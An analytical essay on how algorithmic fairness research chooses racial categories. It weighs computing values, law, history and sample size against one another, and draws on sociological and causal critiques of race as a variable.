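Even when a formula can be applied to any group, findings about one group may not hold for others. The most direct test is the Bank Marketing experiment by Simson and colleagues, which used records of a bank's sales calls and models that predict whether a customer will open a savings deposit. The fairness rankings of the same models hardly correlated between versions of the data. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on the other.

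The versions use age, job or marital status, rather than race, as the protected attribute, and those that use age divide it in three ways. One division compares people aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older. The versions also use two different files from the same source. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the instability comes from changing the attribute rather than the cut-off or the file. Chance may also have contributed, although the team averaged each score over ten random splits of the data.

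Simson and colleagues found similar instability when they tested algorithms designed for fairness. Wang cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling differences between training and test data, which also gave inconsistent results across datasets and attributes. So if a researcher shows that a method works for age and concludes that it works for "protected attributes", the experiment provides little evidence that it works for race, even though the same formula can be applied to race.

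### The case for general methods

The strongest practical argument for general methods is that people use them. Wang acknowledges that organisations often decide whether to measure something based on how easy it is to measure. A company that already has software for measuring racial gaps can check for disability gaps by adding one column. If it had to develop a new method for each group, it might check only the groups that attract the most attention.

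Different forms of discrimination have enough in common for ideas to transfer. American sociologists studied racism before sexism, and in 1951 Helen Mayer Hacker argued for treating women as a minority group so that researchers could apply the same theories to them. Psychologists later adapted measures of covert racism to study covert sexism. If researchers had insisted on a separate theory for each form of discrimination, they might have taken longer to notice the similarities.

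HolisticBias gives some evidence that testing a broad range of identities reaches neglected groups. When someone told BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from Meta, that she was a woman who was hard of hearing, it replied "I'm sorry to hear that" and reassured her that she could still enjoy hiking. It expressed the same sympathy to an autistic father. Smith and colleagues found these responses by putting a very wide range of terms into the same templates. They define bias as any difference in a model's response between groups, and leave users to judge which differences are harmful. That definition is as abstract as A, but it helped reveal a specific harm that a test limited to race and gender would have missed.

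Studies that need data about real people have a much weaker record of covering attributes such as disability and religion. Simson and colleagues examined 36 datasets from fairness research and found information on disability or health in only three, and on religion in none. None of the 233 experiments whose attributes they could identify used disability. Fairness formulas can be applied to such attributes, but researchers had no suitable data or did not use what they had. Simson and colleagues attribute part of the gap to privacy law and to the difficulty of reducing disability to a few categories. General methods have probably helped most in tests of language models, where a researcher can add a group by typing a word.

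Wang accepts much of this case. Wang concentrates on differences because the field has neglected them, but does not claim that they outnumber similarities or that most methods should be specific to one axis. Wang thinks the same measure may serve many groups well when they face a similar harm, such as unequal pay, and that a single axis may be enough to refute a claim that a model is fair. Even so, a measure that works for every group will overlook harms that only some groups experience, such as misgendering.

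Attention to context does not always require more categories. Wang points out that when the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality in 1989, she discussed only Black and white women and men, because those groups were enough to make her argument. By this standard, a fairness researcher could compare only Black and white defendants, but would have to explain why those two groups matter in the court under study.

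## Whether the values of computer science explain the choice of categories

Few fairness researchers explain why the racial groups they compare matter in the setting they study, so Abdu and colleagues had to infer the reasons from other evidence. Set out as premises, their argument is roughly this:

1. Fairness researchers hold the values of performance and generalisability.
2. These values favour racial schemas that are abstract or have few categories.
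3. The schemas in fairness papers are in fact mostly abstract or have few categories.
4. Other explanations account for this less well.

The evidence for the third premise is strong. The other three need more scrutiny, especially the last.

### How often the papers express each value

Abdu and colleagues counted how many of their 60 papers express each value.

| Value | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
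| Performance (accuracy, effectiveness, efficiency) | 30 | 50% |
| Justice (equity, equality, merit) | 27 | 45% |
| Non-maleficence (less harm or risk, privacy, safety) | 22 | 37% |
| Real-world applicability | 20 | 33% |
| Epistemic values (certainty, consistency, objectivity, precision) | 17 | 28% |
| Contextuality | 12 | 20% |
| Generalisability | 12 | 20% |

Performance is the most common value, but it appears in only three more papers than justice, and the order depends on how Abdu grouped the values. A single "ethical" value combining justice and non-maleficence would be more common than performance if at least four of the 22 non-maleficence papers did not also express justice.

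The count for generalisability fits the argument less well. Abdu and colleagues write that this value appears "often", yet it ties with contextuality, its supposed opposite, for last place in the table. Birhane's team found it in 89% of influential machine learning papers. The two teams coded papers differently, but if fairness researchers inherited the value from machine learning, they mention it much less than their predecessors did.

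Researchers can value generality even if they don't mention it, and someone who writes "let A be any protected attribute" has arguably shown that they want a general method. But using that value to explain the abstract category is circular, because the category is also the evidence for the value.

Better evidence comes from researchers who state the value outright. Wang describes a classification of microaggressions (subtle slights, such as calling a Black person "articulate") designed for machine learning. Its stated requirements include being "generalizable across different axes of discrimination". Wang contrasts this with research showing that antisemitic posts have distinctive features that generic descriptions miss. Wang also agrees with Abdu and colleagues that the emphasis on abstraction in fairness research comes from machine learning, though this judgement is based on examples rather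 than a count.

### Which values accompany which ideas of race

Abdu and colleagues also looked at which values and conceptualisations of race occur in the same papers. Describing race as legally protected is common whatever value a paper expresses. Papers that express justice, non-maleficence or contextuality describe race as a social status more often than as a legal category. Descriptions of race as socially salient are frequent in papers that express justice or contextuality but rare in those that express performance, which more typically use the term "sensitive attribute".

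This is the pattern one would expect if values influenced how researchers think about race. It is hard to judge how strong the pattern is, because Abdu and colleagues present it as a heat map in which darker squares mean more papers, and they report no statistical test. If a value and a conceptualisation were unrelated, the expected number of papers with both would be

(papers with the value × papers with the conceptualisation) / 60.

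If performance and sensitivity were unrelated, the expected number of papers with both would be 30 × 17 / 60 = 8.5, so finding nine would not be a sign of a connection.

Abdu alone coded both the values and the conceptualisations of race in the same papers. A coder who expects papers about accuracy to treat race abstractly may unintentionally code borderline passages to fit that expectation. A second person who coded only the values, without seeing the passages about race, could have ruled this out.

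Even a strong association would not show that the values came first. A researcher writing a theoretical paper is likely to use the phrase "sensitive attribute" and discuss accuracy because both are customary in such papers.

The more serious gap is that the comparison leaves out schemas. Abdu and colleagues could have included them, but only 24 of their papers name specific groups, which is too few to settle the question this way. Suppose 14 of the 24 use two groups and 12 express performance as a value. If nine of those 12 used two groups, compared with five of the other 12, the difference would look large (75% against 42%), but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

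For the same reason, the counts do not support the claim that computer science plays an "equally important role" to law. Thirty papers express performance as a value and 27 describe race in terms of legal protection, but these counts measure different things, and neither measures influence on the choice of categories. Elsewhere in the paper, Abdu and colleagues write more cautiously that the many two-group schemas suggest technical motivations "may" matter.

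### What the two values predict

Performance and generalisability favour different schemas. A concern with performance can lead researchers to merge groups, as it did in Friedler's comparison, where merging raised one classifier's accuracy. Generalisability should discourage merging, since a method that handles any number of groups is more general than one that handles two. A researcher who cared most about generality would leave race abstract without limiting it to two values.

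The two halves of the argument therefore need separate evidence, because performance has to explain the two-group schemas and generalisability has to explain the abstract ones. Together, the two kinds of schema cover at least 26 of the 36 papers that formalise race. This total supports the third premise less than it appears to, because finding many schemas of one kind does not confirm the explanation of the other kind.

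A preference for simplicity may explain the two-group schemas better. When Abdu and colleagues discuss why multiracial people are missing, they refer to "the tendency in computer science toward simple, often binary, classification schemas". Simplicity is not among the seven values in their table. Simson and colleagues also link binarisation to convenience, but they say they are speculating.

The best evidence that the habit of dividing people into two groups comes from computing concerns attributes other than race. Researchers who used the Bank Marketing data divided Portuguese customers into two age groups, even though the file gives each customer's age. Neither American racial history nor a shortage of categories in the data can explain that choice. Dwork and colleagues provide an even clearer example, because they let the first two-valued column in their file stand in for a sensitive feature.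 These researchers seem to have expected a group variable to have two values before they considered what it represented.

This supports a computing explanation, but not necessarily one based on performance. A column with two values may make experiments easier without making any method more accurate, and some researchers may use one only because earlier papers did.

### Protected classes and official categories

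Anti-discrimination law is the most obvious rival explanation. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) find it understandable that researchers reduce race to a single variable, because most of the field's points of reference come from legal ideas of discrimination that rely on "census-like data". Law also affects which data exist. Andrus and Villeneuve report that companies' legal teams usually advise against collecting demographic data unless the law requires it.

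Law probably explains why researchers test for race at all, and why so many of them write about "protected" groups. Abdu and colleagues found this language even in papers with no legal purpose. But law doesn't seem to determine which groups researchers use, since none of the 24 papers with specific groups copied the official census categories.

The official categories come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, a standard that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for federal agencies. It is meant to make data on race and ethnicity comparable across federal datasets (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). Grossi outlines its history in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026). OMB adopted the standard in 1977 and revised it in 1997 to let people select more than one race. The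 1997 version, which has five races and a separate question about Hispanic origin, was in force when researchers wrote the papers in Abdu's sample. In 2024 OMB added a Middle Eastern or North African category and combined the two questions into one with seven categories.

Researchers who treated Hispanic as an alternative to Black and white departed from the official format in 2018, but would have been closer to it after 2024. The census test therefore looks less decisive, since some of the schemas that failed it resembled ones the government later adopted.

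The 2024 standard remains in force, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the revisions still applied but gave agencies more time to follow them. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that this delayed the 2029 deadline for collecting data under the new standard by six months, and that officials were considering whether to use the new categories at all. In March 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans and left the other deadlines unchanged.

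NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration also proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census, which has covered race since the first count in 1790. According to Grossi, the proposal would not end demographic questions in the American Community Survey, a separate and more frequent survey. This distinction matters to fairness researchers because Folktables, the newer alternative to the Adult dataset, comes from that survey.

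Besides setting statistical standards, the law covers discrimination cases, in which courts and regulators often compare two groups at a time. The four-fifths rule, for instance, compares one group's selection rate with another's. A researcher who compares Black and white defendants is therefore making an ordinary legal comparison, even without taking the categories from a census form. Law can explain why researchers compare groups in pairs, but not why they compare only one pair.

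The law also does not always define what counts as racial. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, examines how courts decide when a variable, such as a postcode, stands in for race. It argues that algorithm developers now make this decision, once reserved for judges, using their own intuitions about race. If so, researchers who want to follow the law still have to make choices that it leaves open, and their professional values could influence those choices.

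### New York City's 2% rule

A New York City rule designed specifically for audits of algorithms requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that auditors must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The racial categories, which include "Two or More Races", come from a federal report on employers' workforces.

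The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows auditors to leave a category out of these calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the filtered COMPAS file, that threshold would be about 123 defendants. An auditor could leave out the 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, but would have to include the 509 Hispanic defendants, who make up 8% of the file.

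Most fairness papers that use COMPAS therefore omit more people than this rule would allow. The city adopted the rule after those papers were written, so it cannot have influenced them. But it shows that lawmakers who want a workable test for discrimination can require more than two racial groups.

The threshold deals crudely with small samples, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of people in a group rather than their share of the data. An auditor with a million applicants could omit a group of 19,000, even though a selection rate of 30% in that group would have a standard error of only a third of a percentage point. With 500 applicants, the auditor would have to include a group of ten, where the same selection rate would have a standard error of over 14 points.

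The city's categories come from federal workforce reports, which may also disappear. Grossi writes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects the reports, voted in July 2026 to advance a proposal to end them.

### When the data offer more categories

Inherited data are a good explanation for some omissions. COMPAS, for example, has no label for multiracial defendants. But inherited data cannot explain why researchers nearly always dropped or merged some of the six labels that COMPAS does have.

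Data quality could explain some of these decisions. Lum and colleagues (2020) examined how consistently court records classified people by race, and chose the schema that "introduces the fewest problems with inconsistent classification". A researcher might similarly distrust the Hispanic label in COMPAS if officers had recorded some Hispanic people as white. But removing defendants labelled Hispanic would not solve that problem, because the Hispanic defendants recorded as white would still be in the white group.

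Researchers who used the COMPAS data may also have adopted the comparison that came with it. ProPublica's investigation drew attention to how COMPAS treated Black and white defendants, so anyone who wanted to correct the bias it reported had a good reason to study the same two groups. For COMPAS, this may be the strongest rival explanation, because it accounts for both the number of groups and which groups they were, and does not depend on researchers having cared about performance.

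Imitation of ProPublica's article is a less convincing explanation for the field as a whole. Abdu's sample includes papers on many subjects and datasets, most of which have no equivalent of that article, yet Black/white was still the most common schema. Simson and colleagues also found researchers dividing bank customers into two age groups without a famous investigation to imitate.

### Black and white in American history

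History better explains which groups researchers choose. Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* that Black and white are ranked social statuses, rooted in the practices of the state and other institutions. They criticise analysts for treating these statuses as neutral labels for individuals.

Researchers who study discrimination in a country with a history of slavery and segregation can be expected to pay particular attention to Black and white people. Even the larger schemas in Abdu and colleagues' sample always included both. Abdu and colleagues accept this explanation, citing the legacies of anti-Black racism and white supremacy. They also point out that schemas should vary across settings if researchers are choosing the groups that matter in each one.

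American history also gives researchers some reason to use only two groups. Under the "one-drop rule", a person with any Black ancestry counted as Black, which left no category for people in between. But that history also includes the seizure of Native American land and laws that barred Chinese immigrants, so researchers have plenty of reason to study other groups. It also doesn't explain why three papers compared white people with everyone else, which combines groups with very different histories. Benthall and Haynes themselves stress that racial categories have been politically contested and unstable since the late nineteenth century.

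Computing and history may explain different parts of the same decision. If a researcher in the United States expects a group variable to have two values, Black and white are the obvious choices.

### Small samples are not only a computing problem

Small samples can explain why researchers omit the Asian and Native American defendants in COMPAS, but hardly why they omit the far larger Hispanic group. Wang likewise argues more generally that American racial groups other than Black and white people are often large enough for existing fairness methods.

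Borradaile and colleagues cited small samples as a reason for merging racial groups, but they still used five categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Other and Don't Know. A concern about sample size therefore does not necessarily lead researchers to use only two groups.

It is also debatable whether sample size is a rival explanation or part of the argument. Abdu and colleagues include statistical robustness among the technical reasons that push researchers towards fewer categories, but all quantitative researchers, including epidemiologists and economists, have to worry about small samples. Only four of the papers that Abdu and colleagues studied give a technical reason for their schema. Of the three they quote, only the one from Friedler's team is a clear case of a computing limit determining the schema, because some of the team's algorithms did not accept more than two groups.

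Most researchers who chose specific categories gave no reason, so it is unclear why they chose them. They may have thought using two groups was too normal to need defending, or they may have had a reason but no space to give it. Abdu and colleagues rightly treat the lack of explanation as evidence of the field's norms, but it is not unique to computer science. They also mention that scientists in other fields often fail to justify their racial categories, and that inconsistent categories are common in public health and survey research.

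### Why Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type

These explanations are hardest to separate in Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of face-analysis software. They classified people by skin type instead of race and, unusually, gave several reasons. They noted that skin type is precise, that dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale, and that default camera settings suit lighter-skinned people.

Researchers in almost any science would value precision, although the appeal to it looks like a computer scientist's preference for a variable that is easy to measure. Abdu and colleagues classify precision as an epistemic value rather than as part of performance. The appeal to dermatology relies on a precedent from medicine.

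The point about cameras concerns context and is probably the best of the three reasons. If software fails because a photograph is badly exposed, what matters is how much light a person's skin reflects, not their answer on a census form. Skin type is also more general than American racial labels, since researchers can apply it to faces from any country. Here contextuality and generalisability support the same choice, although Abdu and colleagues present them as in tension.

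Even a legal explanation is possible, because US law lists colour as a protected attribute separate from race. The only explanation that fits poorly is American racial history, which would have favoured the categories Black and white. Supporters of any other explanation could cite this study as evidence.

The later paper by Yang and colleagues is a little more informative. In the sentence that Abdu and colleagues quote from it, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work and the visibility of skin colour, but do not mention cameras. If the rest of the paper follows the same reasoning, the new study kept precedent and ease of measurement as reasons, but not the contextual one. We would expect this if Abdu and colleagues' argument is right, but the evidence is only one sentence from one paper.

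### Studies that could decide between the explanations

Interviews would be the most direct test. Abdu and colleagues recommend them for future work, and Simson and colleagues regret being unable to interview practitioners. An interviewer could ask researchers who reduced the six COMPAS labels to two whether they had considered keeping Hispanic defendants, and what stopped them. The answer "the algorithm took only two groups" would support the performance explanation, while "that was how everyone prepared the data" would support imitation.

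People may misremember such decisions or invent better reasons afterwards, so records from the time would be useful too. Simson and colleagues found public code for 108 of the 280 experiments they examined. Comments in the code, or earlier versions of it, might show whether researchers tried other schemas and why they abandoned them. For future papers, Mickel has designed a form called CIRCSheets for researchers to document why they chose their racial categories and how people were sorted into them.

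Another test would compare researchers from different disciplines who use similar data. If the values of computer science matter, computer scientists should use two groups more often than criminologists or lawyers do, even when the data contain the same labels. The COMPAS papers that Simson and colleagues examined cannot provide this comparison, because too few of them kept more than two groups. The law review article *The Biased Algorithm* fits this prediction, since it focused on Hispanic defendants, but a proper study would need dozens of papers from each discipline. It would also have to account for their different purposes, as a lawyer may be writing about one court while a computer scientist is testing a method.

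An experiment could separate the effect of researchers' purpose from that of their training. Researchers from several fields would receive the same file with six racial labels. A random half would rank fairness methods for a conference paper, and the other half would advise a county on whether its system was fair. If the first half more often reduced race to two groups, the wish to compare performance would be a cause of that choice, not just something researchers mention in the same papers.

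Changes since 2020 make an easier test possible. Abdu and colleagues note that FAccT has become more self-critical and cites more work from the humanities. Some fairness methods now accept many groups, and Folktables has a code for people of two or more races. If researchers who use Folktables still reduce race to Black and white, neither missing labels nor a lack of suitable methods can be the main reason. Counting papers could also show whether researchers have begun to include the Middle Eastern or North African category that OMB added in 2024, although many datasets will not have that label for years.

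## How the argument compares with critiques of race in the social sciences

Sociologists and statisticians debated what racial variables measure, and whether race can be a cause, long before researchers tested algorithms for fairness. Their debate helps to test Abdu and colleagues' argument, because social scientists simplified race without fairness benchmarks or formulas that can be applied to any group. Where social scientists and fairness researchers make the same mistake, the values of computer science are unlikely to be the main reason.

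### Why Zuberi rejects race as a cause

The sociologist Tukufu Zuberi (2000), in *Deracializing Social Statistics*, objected to a common way of using race in regression, a method for estimating how several factors relate to an outcome. A regression for earnings might look like this:

earnings = a + b × Black + c × years of schooling + everything else,

where "Black" is 1 for Black workers and 0 for white ones. If b comes out at −$5,000, Black workers earn $5,000 less on average than white workers with equally long schooling. Researchers often call this the effect of race, as if something about the workers lowered their pay. But b would also be negative if employers underpaid Black workers, or if Black workers had spent the same number of years in worse schools.

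Zuberi argues that researchers define race as an individual attribute fixed at birth, then treat it as something that could change other facts about that person. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, points out that how people interpret b affects policy. They may try to change the workers if they read b as a quality of the workers, or to change employers or schools if they read it as a sign of how others treat those workers.

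Zuberi argues that the main error is in how statisticians interpret racial classification. In Brazil, a person's race can change with social circumstances, so it is clearly not a fixed attribute. He writes that race cannot change this way in the United States, so statisticians there may have measured racial classification correctly and still misunderstood it.

Zuberi (2001), in *Redirect that data*, put the point more bluntly: "Race cannot be a cause because race does not exist." He means that race is not a physical reality, and he does not deny that racial inequality exists. He cites William Bowen and Derek Bok's work on affirmative action as a better model, which examines how a policy affects inequality between racial groups. He also connects treating race as a cause with the origins of modern statistics, since Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists. This history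 may explain where the practice came from, but it does not show that a particular regression is wrong.

Zuberi still wants governments and researchers to use racial data, because abandoning the data in a racially divided world would make discrimination easier to ignore. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), the US National Academies similarly concluded that race is a social construct and that data on it are necessary.

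### One person, several races on record

Survey research casts doubt on Zuberi's suggestion that American statisticians measured race correctly. In *Double-Checking the Race Box*, Saperstein (2006) compared the race interviewers observed with the race people reported in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. The two measures gave substantively different results when used to explain income inequality. Mismatches between them were related to characteristics such as immigrant generation, so they were not random.

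An invented example illustrates the problem. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 workers:

| Own answer | Interviewer's answer | Workers | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 100 | $40,000 |
| Black | White | 20 | $55,000 |
| White | White | 880 | $60,000 |

Based on the workers' own answers, the average Black income is $42,500 and the gap with white workers is $17,500. The gap is about $19,900 if the interviewers' answers are used instead, and neither figure is a mistake.

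Sociologists often ignore the difference between self-identified race and the race that others ascribe, too. Saperstein (2012) notes in *Capturing complexity in the United States* that most data collection treats the two as interchangeable. Saperstein, Kizer and Penner (2016) write in *Making the Most of Multiple Measures* that most social science research on racial inequality uses a single measure of race.

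As Hanna and colleagues explain, Wendy Roth's scheme also divides observed race into what people infer from appearance alone and what they infer from interaction, including a person's accent or surname. Appearance is the better measure for studying racial profiling in public places, and interaction for studying discrimination at work. The distinction matters for software because a face-analysis program can use only appearance, whereas a program that reads job applications may respond to surnames.

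A person's recorded race may change with their economic circumstances as well as their arrest record. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner reported in 2012 that Americans' racial classification changed after events such as receiving welfare. If so, a regression that uses race to explain poverty has some of the causation backwards. *Racial categories in machine learning*, the 2019 paper by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, notes that other researchers attribute these changes to measurement error, but it also cites a study from Hungary in which people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when facing economic hardship.

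Sociologists have also compared ways of measuring race. Hanna and colleagues describe a study by Howell and Emerson that tested five of them. Self-identified race in five categories explained the most variation in measures of income, housing and health inequality. This is partly because merging categories can never increase the share of variation they explain, but the result still gives fairness researchers another reason to hesitate before reducing race to two groups.

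### Whether a person could have been of another race

A claim of discrimination seems to imply that things would have gone differently for someone of another race. The National Academies express this as a difference between two potential outcomes:

effect of discrimination on a Black person's earnings = Yb − Yw,

where Yb is what the person earns as a Black person and Yw is what the same person would earn if white. Nobody can observe both. In a drug trial, researchers get round this problem by giving the drug to a random half of the patients, but they cannot assign people a race at random.

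Some statisticians conclude that race cannot be a cause. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland's slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Holland argued that an attribute such as race can change only if the person changes in some way and is no longer the same unit of study.

James Greiner and Rubin later proposed solving this problem by studying the person making the decision. An experimenter cannot change a job applicant's race, but can change the race an employer perceives. In an audit study, for example, researchers send employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races and compare the replies.

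The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that this overcomes the practical obstacle. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the Black comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. She objects to the idea of race behind the experiment, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

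1. To isolate the effect of race, researchers must compare people who are identical except for race.
2. Racial categories consist of social relations and meanings, built up through practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law.
3. These relations and meanings shape a person's schooling, neighbourhood and income, and how other people interpret those facts.
4. There is therefore no white Eddie Murphy who is otherwise the same person.
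5. Researchers can make the comparison only by reducing race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name, which is not what race is.

Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an action. To recognise discrimination, people need to know how a society's racial categories work and have a view about what is fair given those categories. Suppose an employer says he dismissed a pregnant woman only because she needed physical accommodations. An experiment that separates her pregnancy from her physical needs cannot establish whether this is discrimination, because those needs are part of being pregnant.

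Her article also illustrates the practical stakes with a case in which the US Department of Justice accused a sheriff in Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latinos. One expert had two observers sit in parked cars, count the drivers who broke traffic laws, and note which of them looked Hispanic. The judge excluded this evidence because the observers had used no stated standard for who looked Hispanic. Another expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms, and the judge objected that the analysis ignored factors such as drivers' attitude to the police.

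But drivers' attitudes may depend on how officers treat them. If officers are ruder to Latino drivers, some of those drivers will respond angrily, and an analysis that controls for anger will hide part of the discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann argues that people who debate which variables to control for are really debating which grounds for a decision are fair. The government lost the case in 2015.

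She objects to the claim that audit studies isolate race itself, but she does not reject statistics or the studies themselves. In her view, the studies give good evidence of discrimination because most people agree that employers should treat equally qualified applicants alike.

### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists made the disputed question into a fairness measure. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed that a prediction is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

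P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

X is the person's recorded features, A is their group, whose actual value is a, and Ŷ is the system's prediction. The arrow means "if we set A to this value". The equation must hold for every prediction y and every alternative group a′.

To apply counterfactual fairness, a researcher needs a causal model, a set of equations for how race affects each feature. The researcher uses a person's record to estimate the background factors that race did not influence, changes the person's race in the model, recalculates the features that depend on it, and runs the prediction again. This takes more work than changing only the race column, because other features change too.

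The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) discusses an example from the philosopher Lily Hu that shows how hard it is to define a person's counterpart of another race. Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a predominantly Black high school, and the question is whether an employer treated him fairly in deciding whom to call back. If Jamal faced obstacles that white students did not, his white counterpart might have an average above 3.7 and might not attend the same school.

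Suppose the employer's program calls back anyone with an average of at least 3.8, so it rejects Jamal, who has a 3.7. If a researcher assumes that racial obstacles cost him 0.2 points, his counterpart has a 3.9 and gets a call, so the program is unfair. If the researcher assumes 0.05 points, the counterpart has a 3.75 and is also rejected, so the program is fair. The verdict depends on an assumption about American society that the researcher cannot determine from the data.

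Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart made a related objection in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They drew on philosophical work about social categories and the meaning of "what if" statements, and concluded that the approach can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are. They doubted that most such categories can be changed while everything else needed for the comparison stays fixed, and urged caution about using these methods in high-stakes settings.

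Unlike demographic parity or equalised odds, counterfactual fairness requires researchers to state how they think race affects people's lives, which lets critics challenge those assumptions. But the formula still works with any attribute as A, and a researcher can write down a causal model for race without consulting any work on what race is.

### Pulling race apart

In their 2016 article *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered a way to keep causal methods by treating race as a composite of many elements. A summary quoted in ArtsJournal's *Have We Been Trying To Understand Race In The Wrong Way?* lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status. Researchers cannot change a person's race, but they can change or compare some of its elements.

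Audit studies isolate one element of race by varying a single sign of it, such as a name. Sen and Wasow prefer to call this sign a signal, because an experimenter controls which name an employer reads but not what the employer concludes from it. Other studies compare people within one racial group who differ in a single element. *Racial categories in machine learning* cites several such studies, in which schools and the criminal justice system treated lighter-skinned Black people more favourably than darker-skinned ones, a difference that a Black/white comparison could not have found.

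This reply answers Holland's objection better than it answers Kohler-Hausmann's. Employers respond to a name because of what the racial category means to them, so an experimenter who varies only the name is still relying on the whole category. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that people can believe race is socially constructed and still accept that discrimination because of race implies that race made a difference to how someone was treated.

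The two sides mostly agree about single decisions made by a person, since Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can reveal discrimination. They disagree more about accumulated disadvantage. She points out that Greiner and Rubin's method excludes whatever made applicants different before the decision-maker encountered them.

Much of what fairness researchers study lies in that excluded past. COMPAS did not use race explicitly as an input, so an experiment that changed only a defendant's recorded race would leave the score unchanged and find no discrimination, even though the false positive rates for Black and white defendants are 21 percentage points apart. To investigate further, a researcher would have to vary something that COMPAS does use and decide whether it belongs to the bundle. The bundle of sticks helps researchers state this choice but does not settle it. Someone who considers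 arrest records part of how race works in Florida will reach a different conclusion from someone who considers them neutral facts.

### Detecting segregation instead of race

*Racial categories in machine learning* brought much of this sociology to the fairness conference in 2019. Benthall and Haynes described a dilemma for algorithm designers. A system that ignores race learns the inequality in its data, while one that uses racial labels reinforces the idea that those labels describe natural facts about people.

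Their proposed way out relies on segregation. They argue that society assigns people to racial categories, separates them by category, and gives the separated groups unequal opportunities. The resulting inequality then makes the categories look real. A system could interrupt this cycle by treating segregated groups alike, and it could find those groups without racial labels:

1. Record facts that influence how others classify a person, such as appearance, class and national origin, as a list of zeros and ones.
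2. Add up the lists of everyone in each neighbourhood and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Score each person on that combination and divide people at a cut-off.
5. Use the resulting groups as A in an ordinary fairness method.

In one Florida county, the combination might separate poorer, darker-skinned people of Haitian descent from richer, lighter-skinned people with American-born parents. Elsewhere it might divide people differently, so the groups would suit each place. A second version uses pairs of socially connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

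Benthall and Haynes did not implement or test the idea. They suggested checking whether the groups matched recorded race, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the method had missed racial inequality, or that it had found a form of segregation not yet recognised in politics. The combination that varies most between neighbourhoods might also reflect wealth more than race.

Their design also keeps some of the habits that Abdu and colleagues criticise. It uses one combination and one cut-off to form two groups, then puts those groups into a formula that accepts any attribute A. Drawing on sociology changed the source of the categories, but not the form in which the fairness method uses them.

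Hanna and colleagues agreed with most of the paper's criticism but not its solution. Police officers and employers act on race as they understand it, so a study that replaces race with something similar could miss what they do. Groups based on residential segregation might be of little use for studying courts or schools. People would probably treat the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic testing companies treat their ancestry results as race despite scientists' warnings.

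They recommended studying racism more and race less. They cite research by Rashida Richardson and colleagues on predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast crime. In nine of 13 jurisdictions, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The researchers could identify this serious fairness problem without dividing anyone into racial groups. But their study doesn't produce a score for ranking methods, so it fits poorly in a field that relies on benchmarks.

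### How people come to be placed in a category

Hanna and colleagues asked researchers to document their racial measures, and Mickel developed this request into an argument about racialisation, the process by which people come to have a racial category. The same racial term can refer to different people in different countries. "Black" includes Aboriginal people in Australia, while people in the Dominican Republic use it for Haitians. A Dominican immigrant's answer on the US census may therefore not match how other Americans see that person.

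Mickel also tested whether the choice of racial groups affects a model. Mickel trained six versions of a simple model on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, each using defendants from a different set of racial groups. None received race as an input, and Mickel tested them all on defendants from every group. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants.

| Groups in the training data | Overall accuracy | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Gap (points) |
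|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.8% | 39.7% | 15.2% | 24.5 |
| Black, white | 67.9% | 41.0% | 15.6% | 25.4 |
| White, Hispanic, Other | 68.0% | 35.1% | 14.4% | 20.7 |
| White, Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 12.3% | 22.5 |
| Black, Hispanic, Other | 67.4% | 41.3% | 16.5% | 24.8 |
| Black, Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 16.9% | 24.7 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the racial gap ranged from 20.7 to 25.4 points. Someone who compared the models only by accuracy would have seen no reason to care which groups were in the training data. The models trained without Black defendants wrongly flagged the fewest Black defendants, probably because fewer people in their training data had reoffended, which led them to predict reoffending less often in general.

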